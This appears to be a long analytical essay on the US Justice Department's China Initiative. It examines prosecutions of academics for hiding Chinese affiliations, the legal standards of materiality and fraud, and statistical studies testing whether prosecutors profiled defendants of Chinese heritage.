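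A Department of Justice fact sheet listed ten goals for the initiative. Prosecutors were to find important trade-secret cases and bring them to court promptly, pursue unregistered agents who promoted China's political agenda, and look for bribery by Chinese companies that competed with American ones. Another goal was to develop a strategy for "non-traditional collectors," such as researchers in laboratories and universities who were "being coopted into transferring technology contrary to U.S. interests." That description covers some legal conduct, since scientists can lawfully transfer technology even when the government would prefer they didn't. None of the ten goals mentioned grant applications or undisclosed jobs, which became the subject of the initiative's best-known cases.

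John Demers, who ran the department's National Security Division, led the initiative with a group that included an FBI executive and five US attorneys. One of the five was Andrew Lelling of Massachusetts, whose office later charged professors at Harvard and MIT.

### Counting the cases

The department never published a definition of a China Initiative case, so any statistic about the initiative depends on who drew up the list of cases and when. The department kept a web page of examples, which ranged from hacking and smuggling to lies on grant forms. In December 2021 MIT Technology Review published its own count of 77 cases and 148 defendants. Shortly after its reporters asked for comment, the department revised the web page and removed 39 defendants.

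Only 19 of the 77 cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, the law against stealing trade secrets. Some of the others also involved taking technology, because prosecutors can charge a hacker under computer-crime law and a smuggler under export law. The mix of cases changed over time, and by 2020 about half of the new ones were disclosure cases. Disclosure cases are often easier to prove than theft cases, which may depend on what happened to a file after it reached China.

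MIT Technology Review also found that about a quarter of the defendants had been convicted. The share is low partly because the total includes people still awaiting trial and people outside the reach of American courts. In February 2020, for example, prosecutors charged four Chinese military officers with hacking the credit bureau Equifax, and the officers will presumably never travel to the United States.

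Suppose prosecutors charge ten people, five of whom are in China and two of whom are awaiting trial. If they convict two of the other three, they have convicted 20 percent of the people they charged but 67 percent of those whose cases are over. The second figure is the fairer measure of how strong the cases were. But 67 percent would still be low for federal prosecutors, since about nine in ten federal defendants plead guilty.

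The cases against academics are easier to assess because most of the defendants lived in the United States and appeared in court. After 2018, prosecutors charged around two dozen academics with lying about their affiliations, according to *US dismisses criminal charges against MIT professor accused of hiding China ties*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Fox Business. Eleven of the best-documented cases against professors and medical researchers ended as follows.

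| Researcher | Employer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| James Patrick Lewis | West Virginia University | Pleaded guilty to federal program fraud, 2020 |
| Xiao-Jiang Li | Emory University | Pleaded guilty to filing a false tax return, 2020 |
| Song Guo Zheng | Ohio State University | Pleaded guilty to making false statements, 2020 |
| Qing Wang | Cleveland Clinic | Prosecutors dropped the case, 2021 |
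| Anming Hu | University of Tennessee | Mistrial, then acquittal by the judge, 2021 |
| Charles Lieber | Harvard University | Jury convicted him on all six counts, 2021 |
| Gang Chen | MIT | Prosecutors dropped the case, 2022 |
| Simon Ang | University of Arkansas | Pleaded guilty to one of 59 counts, 2022 |
| Mingqing Xiao | Southern Illinois University | Judge threw out the grant charges; jury convicted him of tax offenses, 2022 |
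| Zhengdong Cheng | Texas A&M University | Pleaded guilty to breaking NASA's China rule and falsifying documents, 2022 |
| Franklin Tao | University of Kansas | Appeals court reversed his last conviction, 2024 |

Seven of the eleven have a conviction that stands. The list is not a random sample, so the conviction rate for academics may be higher or lower. The count also makes the grant cases look stronger than they were, because Li and Xiao were convicted only of tax offenses, and Ang only of lying to the FBI.

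### How prosecutors built a disclosure case

An investigation usually began when agents received a professor's name, for example from a list of talent-program members, a worried university or a tip. They then searched the professor's email and computers for a contract or a Chinese version of the CV, and compared what they found with the forms the professor had filed in the United States. Agents often asked for an interview too, and a professor who falsely denied having the foreign job could also be charged with lying to the FBI.

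The usual charge was making a false statement. The Ninth Circuit's *24.10 False Statement to Government Agency (18 U.S.C. § 1001)*, a model jury instruction for the western states, lists what prosecutors must prove. The defendant must have made a false statement in a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction, and done so willfully, knowing that the statement was untrue and that making it was unlawful. The statement must also have been material, meaning capable of influencing the agency's decisions or activities.

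If the form asked the Ohio chemist only about research grants, and her summer job in Wuhan paid a teaching salary, her answer may not have been false. If her university told her that summer jobs did not count, prosecutors would find it hard to prove that she knew she was breaking the law. If NIH would have funded her research anyway, her lawyer could argue that the omission was immaterial, although prosecutors need to show only that it could have affected the funding decision.

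Prosecutors often added a charge of wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison, compared with five for most false statements. Wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property by deception and the use of electronic communication, such as an emailed grant proposal. Prosecutors argued that a professor who hid a Chinese job had tricked an agency out of its grant money. But the agency had usually received the research it paid for, so judges had to decide whether it had lost anything. Federal courts disagreed about this until 2025.

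### Anming Hu and the rule nobody explained

Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher in Knoxville, was the first professor to go to trial under the initiative. FBI agent Kujtim Sadiku opened the case after receiving information that Hu belonged to the Thousand Talents Plan. Hu denied it in an April 2018 interview, and Sadiku believed him but kept investigating. Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu* reports that the FBI admitted at trial to watching Hu for two years after he refused its request to spy for the United States.

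Since 2011, Congress has barred NASA from using its funds to collaborate bilaterally with China or any Chinese-owned company. When prosecutors eventually charged Hu, they alleged that he had hidden a post at the Beijing University of Technology so that he could get NASA money despite the ban. He led two NASA-funded projects, worth $60,000 and $50,000.

There was good evidence that Anming Hu held a post in Beijing, which Judge Thomas Varlan described in *United States of America v. Anming Hu* (2021), in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee. Hu's contract for 2016 to 2018 offered about 30,000 yuan ($4,700) a month for at least two months' work a year. Each year that he filled in the University of Tennessee's disclosure form, he answered "no" to a question about outside employment. Whether he had to report the job was in some dispute, because the university's policy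 gave payments of more than $10,000 as an example of an interest to disclose, and Hu would have earned about $9,400 a year at the two-month minimum.

Hu had given his university records that showed his ties to Beijing. He reported papers that listed both affiliations, and his tenure application named visiting students from the Chinese university. Neither Sadiku nor the NASA investigator had read all of the annual reports in which Hu described his work.

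The jury deadlocked in June 2021, and Varlan declared a mistrial. Prosecutors said they would try Hu again, but in September Varlan acquitted him on all six counts.

Varlan's first reason was that Hu had not tried to harm NASA. A NASA investigator had testified that the agency was satisfied with the research and that Hu "did not steal money." Varlan relied on an earlier ruling, *Takhalov*, which distinguished deceiving someone from defrauding them. In its example, a man who wants change for a dollar falsely tells his neighbor that his child is ill, so she hurries over and gives him four quarters. He has deceived her, but he has defrauded her only if the dollar he gives her is counterfeit. Varlan thought that Hu had, at worst, deceived NASA while still giving it the research it paid for.

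The judge also found that prosecutors had not proved that Hu understood the NASA rule. Hu's contracts mentioned China and Chinese companies but not Chinese universities. NASA had explained in 2015 guidance that the restriction covered Chinese universities, but there was no evidence that Hu had seen it. His own university had also attached a letter to its proposals stating that the restriction did not apply to its faculty.

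The strongest evidence against Hu was a set of emails from January 2016 in which Yoseph Bar-Cohen, a scientist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, told him that their proposal could not include any collaboration with institutes in China. Varlan accepted that a jury could infer from this that Hu knew not to use a Chinese laboratory for NASA's research. But it doesn't follow that he knew a professorship in Beijing would disqualify him from NASA projects altogether. For the same application, Hu had also offered a letter about his long collaboration with a Chinese laboratory, which is hard to reconcile with an intent to conceal such ties from NASA.

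The government's own conduct did not help its case against Hu. A Tennessee administrator had heard of possible problems with him before she signed the second NASA agreement in 2018, so she had the university's lawyers ask federal agents whether she should sign. The agents said to go ahead. Thomas, writing for the American Institute of Physics, wrote that the acquittal echoed wider criticism that many of the initiative's cases were ill-founded.

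### Gang Chen and the visa cases

Prosecutors arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, in January 2021 and accused him of leaving several Chinese posts off a 2017 grant application to the Energy Department. They dropped the case a year later. *Statement from U.S. Attorney Rachael S. Rollins* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, 2022) attributes the decision to new information about whether the omissions were material to the grant review.

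Much of that information came from the Energy Department. According to Fox Business, one of its officials told prosecutors that the department didn't think Chen had been obliged to disclose the posts, and didn't think it would have refused him the grant had it known about them. This suggested that Chen's answer was not false and did not matter to the grant decision. It seems prosecutors could have learned this before they arrested him.

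Some of the posts were unpaid, and others came from MIT's own partnership with a university in Shenzhen. Chen's lawyer said Chen had never joined a talent program. MIT supported Chen throughout and paid his legal bills, so he was much better able to wait out the prosecution than a professor whose university had suspended him.

In the summer of 2020, the FBI arrested several visiting Chinese researchers on charges of concealing military ties on their visa applications. In July 2021, shortly before the first trial was due, prosecutors dropped the charges against five of them, including Tang Juan, a cancer researcher who had worked at the University of California, Davis.

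The visa form asked applicants whether they had ever served in the military. Prosecutors had a photograph of Tang in uniform, but China's military runs medical schools and hospitals with many civilian employees, some of whom wear uniforms. Shortly before the dismissals, the defense received a draft report in which FBI analysts questioned whether the form made clear that such people should answer yes. The Justice Department did not explain in detail why it dropped the cases. By then the five had spent about a year in detention or under other restrictions, probably longer than the sentences they would have received.

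### Franklin Tao and the form that came too late

The case against Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, began when a visiting scholar who was angry about authorship of a paper demanded $300,000 from him and threatened to report him to the FBI as a "tech spy." When he ignored her, she reported him. Judge Moritz, in the Tenth Circuit's *United States of America v. Feng Tao* (2024), recounts that she later impersonated other people to make more accusations. The FBI found no evidence of espionage.

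In 2017 Tao applied to the Changjiang Scholars Program for a professorship at Fuzhou University, and by January 2018 China's education ministry had chosen him. The draft contract called for five years of full-time work, but Tao already had a full-time job in Kansas. He asked a friend at another university whether he could go part-time in Kansas, and admitted that staying silent about the offer would be a problem if anyone looked into it. He asked a colleague in Kansas the same question but said the offer came from a German university.

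Tao never told his employer about Fuzhou. Over the next few months he recruited students for a laboratory there, had a researcher collect equipment prices, and arranged a semester off from teaching in Kansas, supposedly to concentrate on research. In September 2018 he filed his university's annual disclosure form and left the outside interests section blank. He flew to China that December and spent most of his time there until his arrest the following August. But prosecutors never produced a final signed contract.

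Prosecutors charged Tao with ten counts and dropped two before the trial. In 2022 the jury convicted him on three counts of wire fraud and one of making a false statement, and acquitted him on the other four. The trial judge set aside the fraud verdicts because prosecutors had not proved a scheme to take money or property from the university or the agencies. Only the false-statement conviction remained, which concerned the blank section of the 2018 form.

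In July 2024 the appeals court threw out this conviction as well, by two to one. The majority assumed that the form was false but concluded that it could not have influenced a decision by the Energy Department or NSF about Tao's funding, because no application was pending. Both agencies had approved his grants before September 2018, and Kansas never applied for another one on his behalf. The form was also an internal university document that did not go to the agencies.

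Prosecutors' second argument was that NSF relied on the university to identify conflicts of interest. But NSF's conflict policy covered only financial interests above $10,000 that were connected to the funded research, and prosecutors had not shown that Tao had one. The Energy Department had no such policy. Prosecutors also noted that both agencies suspended Tao's grants, but the suspensions came after his indictment. Moritz wrote that the government "may not manufacture materiality by charging someone with a federal crime."

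Judge Briscoe, who dissented, thought it was enough that the agencies were funding Tao's research when he hid a competing claim on his time. This seems right about what a funding agency would want to know. The majority answered that the law punishes lies capable of affecting an actual decision, and that an agency's general interest in the truth is not a decision. If Kansas had sent NSF a new proposal that October that omitted Fuzhou, the same silence might well have been a crime.

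### The cases prosecutors won

Prosecutors did better when someone had asked the scientist a direct question. Turab Lookman worked at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. A counterintelligence officer there asked whether he had applied to the Thousand Talents Plan or been recruited by it. Lookman said no, although he had applied and been accepted. The question was hard to misunderstand, and the answer clearly mattered because the laboratory had to decide whether to trust him with secrets. Prosecutors did not charge Lookman with passing on secrets, but he pleaded guilty to one false-statement count in January 2020, and a judge sentenced him to five years' probation and a $75,000 fine.

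Simon Ang, an electrical engineer at the University of Arkansas, faced 59 counts. Prosecutors agreed to drop 58 of them the day after the Chen dismissal, as the law firm Arnold & Porter noted in *Uncertain Future for China Initiative After It Closes Two Cases* (2022). Ang admitted lying to the FBI about whether his name was on patents in China, and received a sentence of a year and a day. Because of the plea, prosecutors did not have to prove in court that his grant applications were fraudulent.

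Song Guo Zheng's case fits the government's original description of the problem better than any of these other cases. He studied autoimmune disease at Ohio State and used about $4 million in NIH grants while hiding his membership in a Chinese talent program and his research support from China. The FBI arrested him in Anchorage in May 2020 as he prepared to board a charter flight to China with two laptops, three phones, several silver bars and deeds to Chinese property. He pleaded guilty to making false statements. A judge sentenced him to 37 months in prison and ordered him to repay more than $3.4 million to NIH and about $413,000 to Ohio State.

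Zheng's case differed from Hu's largely because of the money and his attempt to leave. Zheng had hidden his Chinese support from the agency funding closely related work, so there was little doubt about why the concealment mattered. He was convicted of deceiving NIH and his university, but prosecutors did not charge him with stealing trade secrets.

Charles Lieber, the chair of Harvard's chemistry department, was the initiative's best-known defendant and, unlike most of the others, is not of Chinese descent. His Thousand Talents contract with Wuhan University of Technology offered up to $50,000 a month, plus about $158,000 a year for living expenses and more than $1.5 million for a laboratory. He hid the contract from Harvard, and in 2018 he told Defense Department investigators that he had never been asked to join the program. Harvard, relying on what he had told it, also gave NIH a false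 account.

In December 2021 a jury convicted Lieber on all six counts, two for false statements and four for false tax returns and an unreported Chinese bank account. The tax counts were hard to contest because they did not depend on any agency's disclosure rules. Lieber had also admitted in a recorded interview after his arrest that he brought cash home from Wuhan. Prosecutors did not accuse him of giving China any secrets. Fox News reported that Lieber, who had cancer, served two days in prison and six months of house arrest.

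Lieber now works openly in China. Chemistry World's *Harvard's former chemistry chair takes new position at Chinese university* reports that he joined Tsinghua University's graduate school in Shenzhen full-time on April 28, 2025, about when his court supervision ended. He also runs i-BRAIN, a state-funded institute in the city that works on connecting brains to computers. The Shenzhen government provides the entire 2026 budget of i-BRAIN's parent academy, which is about $153 million, nearly 18 percent more than the year before, according to Malay Mail (2026).

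John Donoghue, a pioneer of brain implants at Brown University, told Reuters that China's support for research on primates would be very attractive to a scientist facing American regulations and funding problems. Lieber had served his sentence and was free to take a job in China, though Fox News wrote that he "fled" there. He took the new post openly, and it gives Shenzhen far more of his time than the hidden contract gave Wuhan, but it is not evidence that he passed secrets in the 2010s.

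### When a talent application accompanied theft

Xiaorong You's case did involve stolen secrets. She was a chemist who worked for Coca-Cola in Atlanta and then for Eastman Chemical in Tennessee, where she had access to formulas for the coatings inside drink cans. The coatings keep the drink from reacting with the metal, and several companies had spent nearly $120 million developing versions without bisphenol A, a chemical that may be harmful. She copied the formulas and planned to make the coatings in China with a local company, the Weihai Jinhong Group.

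As part of the business plan, Xiaorong You applied for a Thousand Talents award, with her Chinese partner's help, to bring government money to the new company. In April 2021 a jury convicted her of economic espionage, trade-secret theft and wire fraud, and a judge later sentenced her to 14 years in prison. An appeals court upheld the convictions in 2023 but ordered a new sentencing because the judge had made errors in estimating the loss.

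The jury had to find that Xiaorong You meant to benefit the Chinese government, but not that any official had asked her to steal the formulas or knew that she had. The case is good evidence that a talent program could give a thief a reason to steal and the money to use what she took, though an honest chemist with her own invention could have submitted much the same application.

After the initiative ended, prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer. He had copied confidential files on the company's AI computing systems and then applied to a Shanghai talent program, promising to help bring China's computing infrastructure up to international levels. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft.

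### How much an acquittal says

An acquittal shows that prosecutors failed to prove at least one part of a crime, but the professor may still have done what they described. The answer differs from case to case. Tao misled his university about Fuzhou, as the judges who cleared him assumed, and Kansas could reasonably have disciplined him for it. Hu left a second post off his forms, but he mentioned Beijing so often elsewhere that carelessness or confusion is a plausible explanation. Chen was the least at fault, since the agency he had supposedly deceived did not think he was required to disclose the information.

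The investigations are more informative about espionage than the verdicts are. The FBI suspected both Hu and Tao of spying, spent a long time looking for evidence and found none. A NASA investigator testified that he had no evidence that Hu took grant money to China or had anyone there working on the projects. A thorough search that finds nothing is evidence of innocence, though it can't rule out every private conversation. But two such searches are weak evidence about the thousands of scientists whom nobody investigated, and the FBI may have found more in cases that remain secret.

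The convictions for nondisclosure have similar limits, because prosecutors did not have to prove why a scientist had lied. Lieber's unpaid taxes gave him sufficient motive for at least some of his lies.

Some of the acquittals also depended on a view of fraud that the Supreme Court has since rejected. *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) concerned a contractor that won painting jobs in Philadelphia by promising to buy supplies from a disadvantaged business, but used that business only to pass along invoices. The contractor argued that Pennsylvania had lost nothing because the painting was satisfactory. The justices upheld the fraud convictions because the contractor had obtained the state's money through a material lie. They listed *Takhalov*, the ruling with the neighbor and the four quarters, among the decisions that had taken the opposite view.

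Varlan's first reason for acquitting Hu would therefore probably fail today. The new ruling would not affect his finding that Hu did not understand the NASA rule, which was enough on its own to acquit him. It also would not have saved the false-statement case against Tao, because a falsehood must still be material.

The justices did not settle how important a lie must be to count as fraud. The Congressional Research Service's *Kousisis v. United States and the Reach of Federal Fraud Statutes* (2025) describes two possible tests. Under the looser test, a lie is material if a reasonable person would attach importance to it, and a hidden professorship in Beijing might easily qualify. Under the stricter test, the lie must go to the essence of the bargain, so prosecutors would have to show that a researcher without Chinese ties was a central part of what NASA was paying for. Justice Gorsuch worried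 that a babysitter who lies about her criminal record but takes excellent care of the children could become a federal felon. A professor who does good research but hides a summer job is in much the same position, and until the courts choose a test, her lawyer cannot tell her with confidence whether she has committed fraud.

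## Ethnic profiling: the statistical evidence and the end of the initiative

MIT Technology Review counted 148 defendants in China Initiative cases, of whom 130, or 88 percent, were of Chinese heritage. Critics often cite the figure as evidence of ethnic profiling. It looks damning beside the Chinese American share of the US population, which *Red Scare?* (Fang and Li, 2021) puts at about 1.5 percent.

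A fair test would compare the defendants with everyone who committed such offenses, including those who got away with it, rather than with the US population, because most Americans have no opportunity to conceal a job in China. China's recruiters favor people with family, language or old classmates in China, and very few scientists without Chinese ancestry joined the youth branch of the Thousand Talents Plan. If 90 percent of the people who concealed Chinese jobs were of Chinese heritage, an investigator who chose cases at random would also find that about 90 percent of them involved people of Chinese heritage. The 148 defendants also include people living in China, and almost anyone American prosecutors charge there will be ethnically Chinese.

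The figure doesn't rule out profiling by the Justice Department either, because nobody knows the true share among offenders. If that share was 60 percent, 88 percent would be alarming. An agency can also produce the pattern it expects to find. *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”* (Kim, 2018) borrows an argument that the legal scholar David Harris made about traffic stops. Police who believe that Black drivers carry drugs search more of their cars, find more drugs in them and take this as confirmation. Similarly, if FBI agents check the outside jobs of chemists with ties to Wuhan but not of chemists with ties to Munich, most of the hidden jobs they find will be in Wuhan.

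More informative studies look at what happened to defendants in court, where weak cases tend to fail.

### Andrew Kim's studies of trade-secret cases

Andrew Kim, a lawyer and visiting scholar at South Texas College of Law, studied people charged under the Economic Espionage Act. The act applies whether an engineer takes files to a local competitor or sends them to China, so the domestic cases provide a comparison group. Kim searched federal court records, and his 2018 article covers 187 people charged in 136 cases from 1997 to 2015. The search missed some cases, apparently because clerks had entered the charges incorrectly, and Kim treats the cases he found as a random sample.

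Court records rarely give a defendant's race, so Kim sorted the defendants by name into Chinese, other Asian, Western and Arabic. He looked up ambiguous names in news coverage and on Facebook, and a second researcher checked the results. The method misclassifies some people whose names come from marriage or adoption. It probably undercounts Asian defendants slightly, because Asian American women marry outside their ethnic group more often than Asian American men do, and many take their husbands' names.

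The share of defendants with Chinese names rose from 17 percent before 2009 to 52 percent afterward. Kim could not tell whether more people were stealing secrets for China or the Justice Department was looking harder for them. In 2013 President Obama promised a stronger response to Chinese espionage, but the share had already risen by then.

Kim also counted defendants as "possibly innocent" if they were acquitted, had all their charges dismissed or pleaded guilty only to making false statements. By this definition, 21 percent of Chinese defendants and 11 percent of Western ones were possibly innocent. The Chinese group included only ten such people, and if three of them had lost their cases, its figure would have been about 15 percent. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant in a one-sided test, which looks for a gap in only one direction and is easier to pass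 than the usual two-sided test.

Kim (2021), in *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions*, extended the data to 276 people charged between 1996 and 2020 and found similar gaps. The Committee of 100, an organization of prominent Chinese Americans that campaigns against profiling, published the study and helped carry it out.

| | Chinese names | Western names |
|---|---|---|
| Possibly innocent | 25% | 11% |
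| Average sentence after conviction | 27 months | 12 months |
| Went to prison after conviction | 80% | 51% |
| Received a summons instead of being arrested | 22% | 62% |
| Denied bail | 8.2% | 1.6% |
| Justice Department issued a press release | 83% | 51% |

The "possibly innocent" category may include guilty defendants, because prosecutors sometimes drop charges when a defendant agrees to testify against someone else or a judge excludes important evidence. The study's summary nevertheless states that defendants with Asian names were more than twice as likely to be "falsely accused," which is more than Kim could establish. He also estimated that as many as one in three Asian American defendants may have been innocent of the original accusation, but he assumed that people were US citizens unless an indictment or press release identified them as foreign.

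The sentencing gap is hard to interpret because Kim had no measure of how serious each theft was. Judges give longer sentences for more valuable secrets, and a person who steals an entire production process for a Chinese competitor may deserve more time than one who keeps a customer list. The bail comparison rests on few cases, since the percentages imply that judges denied bail to fewer than ten Chinese and Western defendants combined. Kim's evidence on flight is more useful. Of 249 people released on bail, only one, a Chinese citizen, fled, while 25 other Chinese citizens on bail stayed to face their charges.

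The press releases could distort the public's view of espionage even if every prosecution were fair. Suppose prosecutors charge 100 people with Chinese names and 100 with Western names. At the rates Kim found, the department would publicize the cases of 83 defendants with Chinese names and 51 with Western names, so a newspaper reader would conclude that over 60 percent of the thieves were Chinese. One innocent explanation for the difference is that theft for a foreign rival is bigger news than a dispute between two American companies.

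Kim considered several explanations for the failed cases. Unconscious bias might lead prosecutors to treat ambiguous evidence as conclusive when the suspect fits their idea of a spy. Prosecutors might also file charges before they understand the evidence because they fear the suspect will escape to China, which has no extradition treaty with the United States. In 2015, for example, they charged Xiaoxing Xi, a Temple University physicist, over blueprints for a supposedly secret device, then dropped the case when they learned that the blueprints showed a different device and were public.

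### The outcome test

Economist Hanming Fang of the University of Pennsylvania and Ming Li, then at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, tried to distinguish prejudice from a reasonable belief that Chinese suspects were more likely to be guilty. They used an outcome test, an idea from the economist Gary Becker.

Suppose prosecutors charge a Western suspect only when they have at least a 70 percent chance of winning, but charge a Chinese suspect at 50 percent. Their weakest Chinese cases will then fail more often than their weakest Western ones. This holds even if Chinese suspects commit far more of the thefts, because additional thefts produce more cases without making any case weaker. A higher failure rate among one group's weakest cases therefore suggests that prosecutors apply a lower standard when charging that group.

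Researchers can easily observe the average case but not the weakest one. Prosecutors might, for example, require at least a 60 percent chance of conviction before charging anyone. If two Western suspects have chances of 60 and 100 percent, and two Chinese suspects have chances of 60 and 70 percent, prosecutors will charge all four. They can expect to convict 80 percent of the Western defendants but only 65 percent of the Chinese ones, even though they applied the same standard to both groups. Economists call this the infra-marginality problem.

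Fang and Li's first answer is a model in which potential thieves react to the risk of prosecution. A prosecutor gains 1 from a conviction and loses *t* by bringing a case, where *t* is between 0 and 1 and can include reluctance to charge someone who may be innocent. If members of a group steal with probability *P*, charging one of them yields *P* − *t* on average. Prosecutors charge everyone in the group when *P* is above *t*, which makes stealing no longer worthwhile, and nobody when *P* is below *t*, which makes stealing safe. The only stable result is therefore *P* = *t*. Prosecutors then charge each member of the group with probability *v*/(*v* + *j*), where *v* is a thief's gain from escaping prosecution and *j* is the loss from facing it.

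Prejudice in this model means a lower *t* for Chinese suspects. If *t* is 0.8 for Western suspects and 0.7 for Chinese suspects, prosecutors will win convictions against 80 percent of the Western defendants they charge and 70 percent of the Chinese defendants. Everyone in a group has the same chance of conviction, so the average case is no stronger than the weakest one, and researchers can safely compare the groups' average conviction rates.

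The model describes trade-secret cases poorly. Economists devised it for highway searches, in which an officer decides whether to open a car's trunk without knowing what is inside, whereas prosecutors usually examine evidence about a particular person before filing charges. An engineer deciding whether to copy a file probably does not know how often prosecutors charge people of the same ethnicity. Fang and Li acknowledge that the test is only as credible as the model.

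The analysis covered 253 cases filed from November 1996 to June 2021, with 419 defendants, including 35 companies. Among defendants whose cases had ended, 30 of 99 Chinese defendants (30.3 percent) had their charges dismissed or won an acquittal, compared with 39 of 215 others (18.1 percent). Chinese defendants faced an average of 4.4 counts of trade-secret theft and the others 2.6, but both groups were convicted of about one count on average. This suggests that prosecutors overcharged Chinese defendants, although adding counts to gain leverage in plea bargaining is common in federal court.

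Fang and Li left out 33 fugitives, 24 of them Chinese, which makes a considerable difference to the result. If all 33 had been tried and convicted, the failure rate would have been about 24 percent for Chinese defendants and 17 percent for others, a gap small enough to be due to chance. That is an extreme assumption, since flight does not prove guilt. Ellen Chen Yeh, a former Texas Instruments employee, stayed in China for years after her indictment, and a jury acquitted her on every count when she went on trial. Another 68 cases were still pending, more than half of them against Chinese defendants. Defendants in the same case also tend to win or lose together, so the sample contains less independent evidence than its size suggests.

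To avoid the problem with averages, Fang and Li also examined cases that seemed borderline, including those in which some defendants were convicted and others were not, and those of people who received only probation. Chinese defendants in this sample were about 12 percentage points more likely to avoid conviction. But the way the sample was selected may have created part of this gap. Convicted Chinese defendants received probation less often, so fewer of them qualified for the sample, which raised the share of dismissals among the Chinese defendants in it. Most of the results held under narrower definitions that did not use probation, which somewhat eases this concern.

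Citizenship did not seem to explain the gap. Fang and Li found that Chinese Americans were 13 percentage points more likely to have their cases dismissed than other US citizens, and that they fared no better than Chinese nationals. Citizens with homes and families in the United States have less reason to leave, so this is evidence against Kim's suggestion that prosecutors were rushing to stop people from fleeing. Prosecutors may still have misjudged who was likely to flee.

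The effect of a defendant's ethnicity is much harder to separate from the effect of the country that stood to benefit. In cases involving China, 137 of the 183 defendants had Chinese names and only 17 had Western ones, which is too few to settle the question. Prosecutors may have accepted weaker evidence against anyone accused of helping China, whatever the person's background. Such a policy would be based on the country, though people of Chinese descent would bear most of the harm. Cases involving China may also be harder to prove because witnesses and documents are there.

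Fang and Li acknowledge that deterrence is another possible motive. According to Kim's 2021 study, Andrew Lelling, the US attorney who helped lead the China Initiative, said of NIH's letters about scientists in the Thousand Talents Plan that "you want a little bit of fear out there." A prosecutor who wants to frighten potential thieves may bring a case he would otherwise have dropped. He could do so without disliking Chinese people, but the case would harm an innocent defendant just as much.

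### The stock-market test

Fang and Li also used share prices to gauge what investors thought of the charges. If investors believe that someone has stolen a company's secrets, its shares should fall when prosecutors announce the charges, and fall less if investors expect the case to collapse. Fang and Li paired each victim company with a similar company in the same industry, forming 117 pairs, and compared their share prices before and after the filing.

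Over a 20-day window, victims' shares fell about 4 percent relative to the companies they were paired with when the defendants were not Chinese, and about 2 percent when they were. Fang and Li interpret this as a sign that investors took the Chinese cases less seriously because they expected more dismissals.

The difference in dismissals is too small to explain why share prices fell less in the Chinese cases. Prosecutors convicted about 82 percent of the other defendants and 70 percent of the Chinese ones. If investors adjusted only for those odds, a 4 percent fall in the other cases would imply a fall of about 3.4 percent in the Chinese cases, not 2 percent. Other factors probably contributed, such as company size, since losing the same formula hurts a small manufacturer more than a large one. Investors may also worry less about a new competitor in China than about one that already sells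 to the victim's customers. The share prices therefore add little to the evidence from the courts.

The difference in dismissals remains reasonable evidence that prosecutors brought weaker trade-secret cases against Chinese defendants, but it is less convincing evidence that they did so because of ethnicity. Neither Kim nor Fang and Li tested how the department handled professors who hid foreign jobs, because prosecutors charged those cases under laws other than the Economic Espionage Act. Kim found that only 3 percent of cases under the Act alleged theft from an academic or government research institution. A comparable study of disclosure cases would need a comparison group, such as professors who hid jobs in Germany or Canada, but prosecutors rarely charged anyone for that.

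### The department's review

The Justice Department had rejected accusations of profiling well before the initiative began. According to Kim's 2018 article, after members of Congress raised the cases of Xi and another Chinese American scientist in 2015, the department replied that the FBI and the prosecutors had given assurances that race played no role. Such assurances could be sincere but wrong, since people can be biased without knowing it.

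Matthew Olsen took over the department's National Security Division in late 2021 and began reviewing the China Initiative, meeting with critics that included civil rights groups and scientists. He announced his conclusions on February 23, 2022, at George Mason University, and said in the question period that he had found no indication of bias, according to Axios' *DOJ ends China Initiative after racial profiling accusations* (2022).

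But in *Countering Nation-State Threats*, the speech announcing the decision, Olsen (2022) conceded that grouping cases under the initiative's name had "helped give rise to a harmful perception" that the department applied a lower standard to cases connected with China, or viewed people with racial, ethnic or family ties to China differently. He thought this perception was damaging national security because people whom the Chinese government targets were losing trust in the department.

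Fang and Li had tested for such a lower standard five months earlier. In his speech, Olsen did not mention their work or Kim's and gave no figures on dismissals by ethnicity. He described the review as forward-looking and said its main question was whether the initiative still served the department's needs. His finding deserves some weight because he could see files that outside researchers could not. But a reviewer who reads files one at a time may find a plausible reason for each charge and still miss a pattern across hundreds of them.

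### What changed in February 2022

The decision ended the China Initiative's name and its separate framework for cases. Its replacement, the Strategy for Countering Nation-State Threats, also covers Russia, Iran and North Korea. The department kept prosecuting espionage, trade-secret theft, hacking and export violations linked to China, and Olsen told reporters he was not "taking any tools off the table" (Tucker, 2022, *U.S. drops name of Trump's 'China Initiative' counter-espionage effort after criticism*).

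The FBI's work also continued. Its director, Christopher Wray, had said in January that it had more than 2,000 China-related cases and was opening a new one every 12 hours (Michigan Public, *The Justice Department is ending its controversial China Initiative*, 2022). That is about 730 new cases a year, while MIT Technology Review counted 77 prosecutions over the initiative's first three years. The FBI's figure does not reliably show how many scientists were under suspicion, because it includes hacking and the harassment of Chinese dissidents, and some investigations stay secret for years.

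The main practical change was that the National Security Division in Washington would take an active part in supervising cases involving academics, which local US attorneys had often led. It would consider the evidence that a scientist meant to deceive, whether the omission was material, and whether the case was connected to national or economic security. If the case was weak on these points, the government could seek a civil penalty or leave the matter to the funding agency. A scientist who voluntarily corrected an old form and resolved the agency's questions would have a good argument against prosecution.

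Under this policy, the Ohio chemist with a summer job in Wuhan would probably have received a letter from NIH instead of being arrested, provided that she came forward and her work had no security implications. But Olsen's policy only guided prosecutors' discretion. The law on false statements stayed the same, and a later official could change the policy without asking Congress.

Olsen also declined to apply the new approach to academics already facing charges, saying he was "comfortable" with those cases. Franklin Tao went on trial the following month. Ambrose (2022) notes in *Discarding 'China Initiative' Label, DOJ Pledges Prosecutorial Restraint on Research Security* that Olsen did not address complaints that some prosecutions were baseless or violated defendants' rights.

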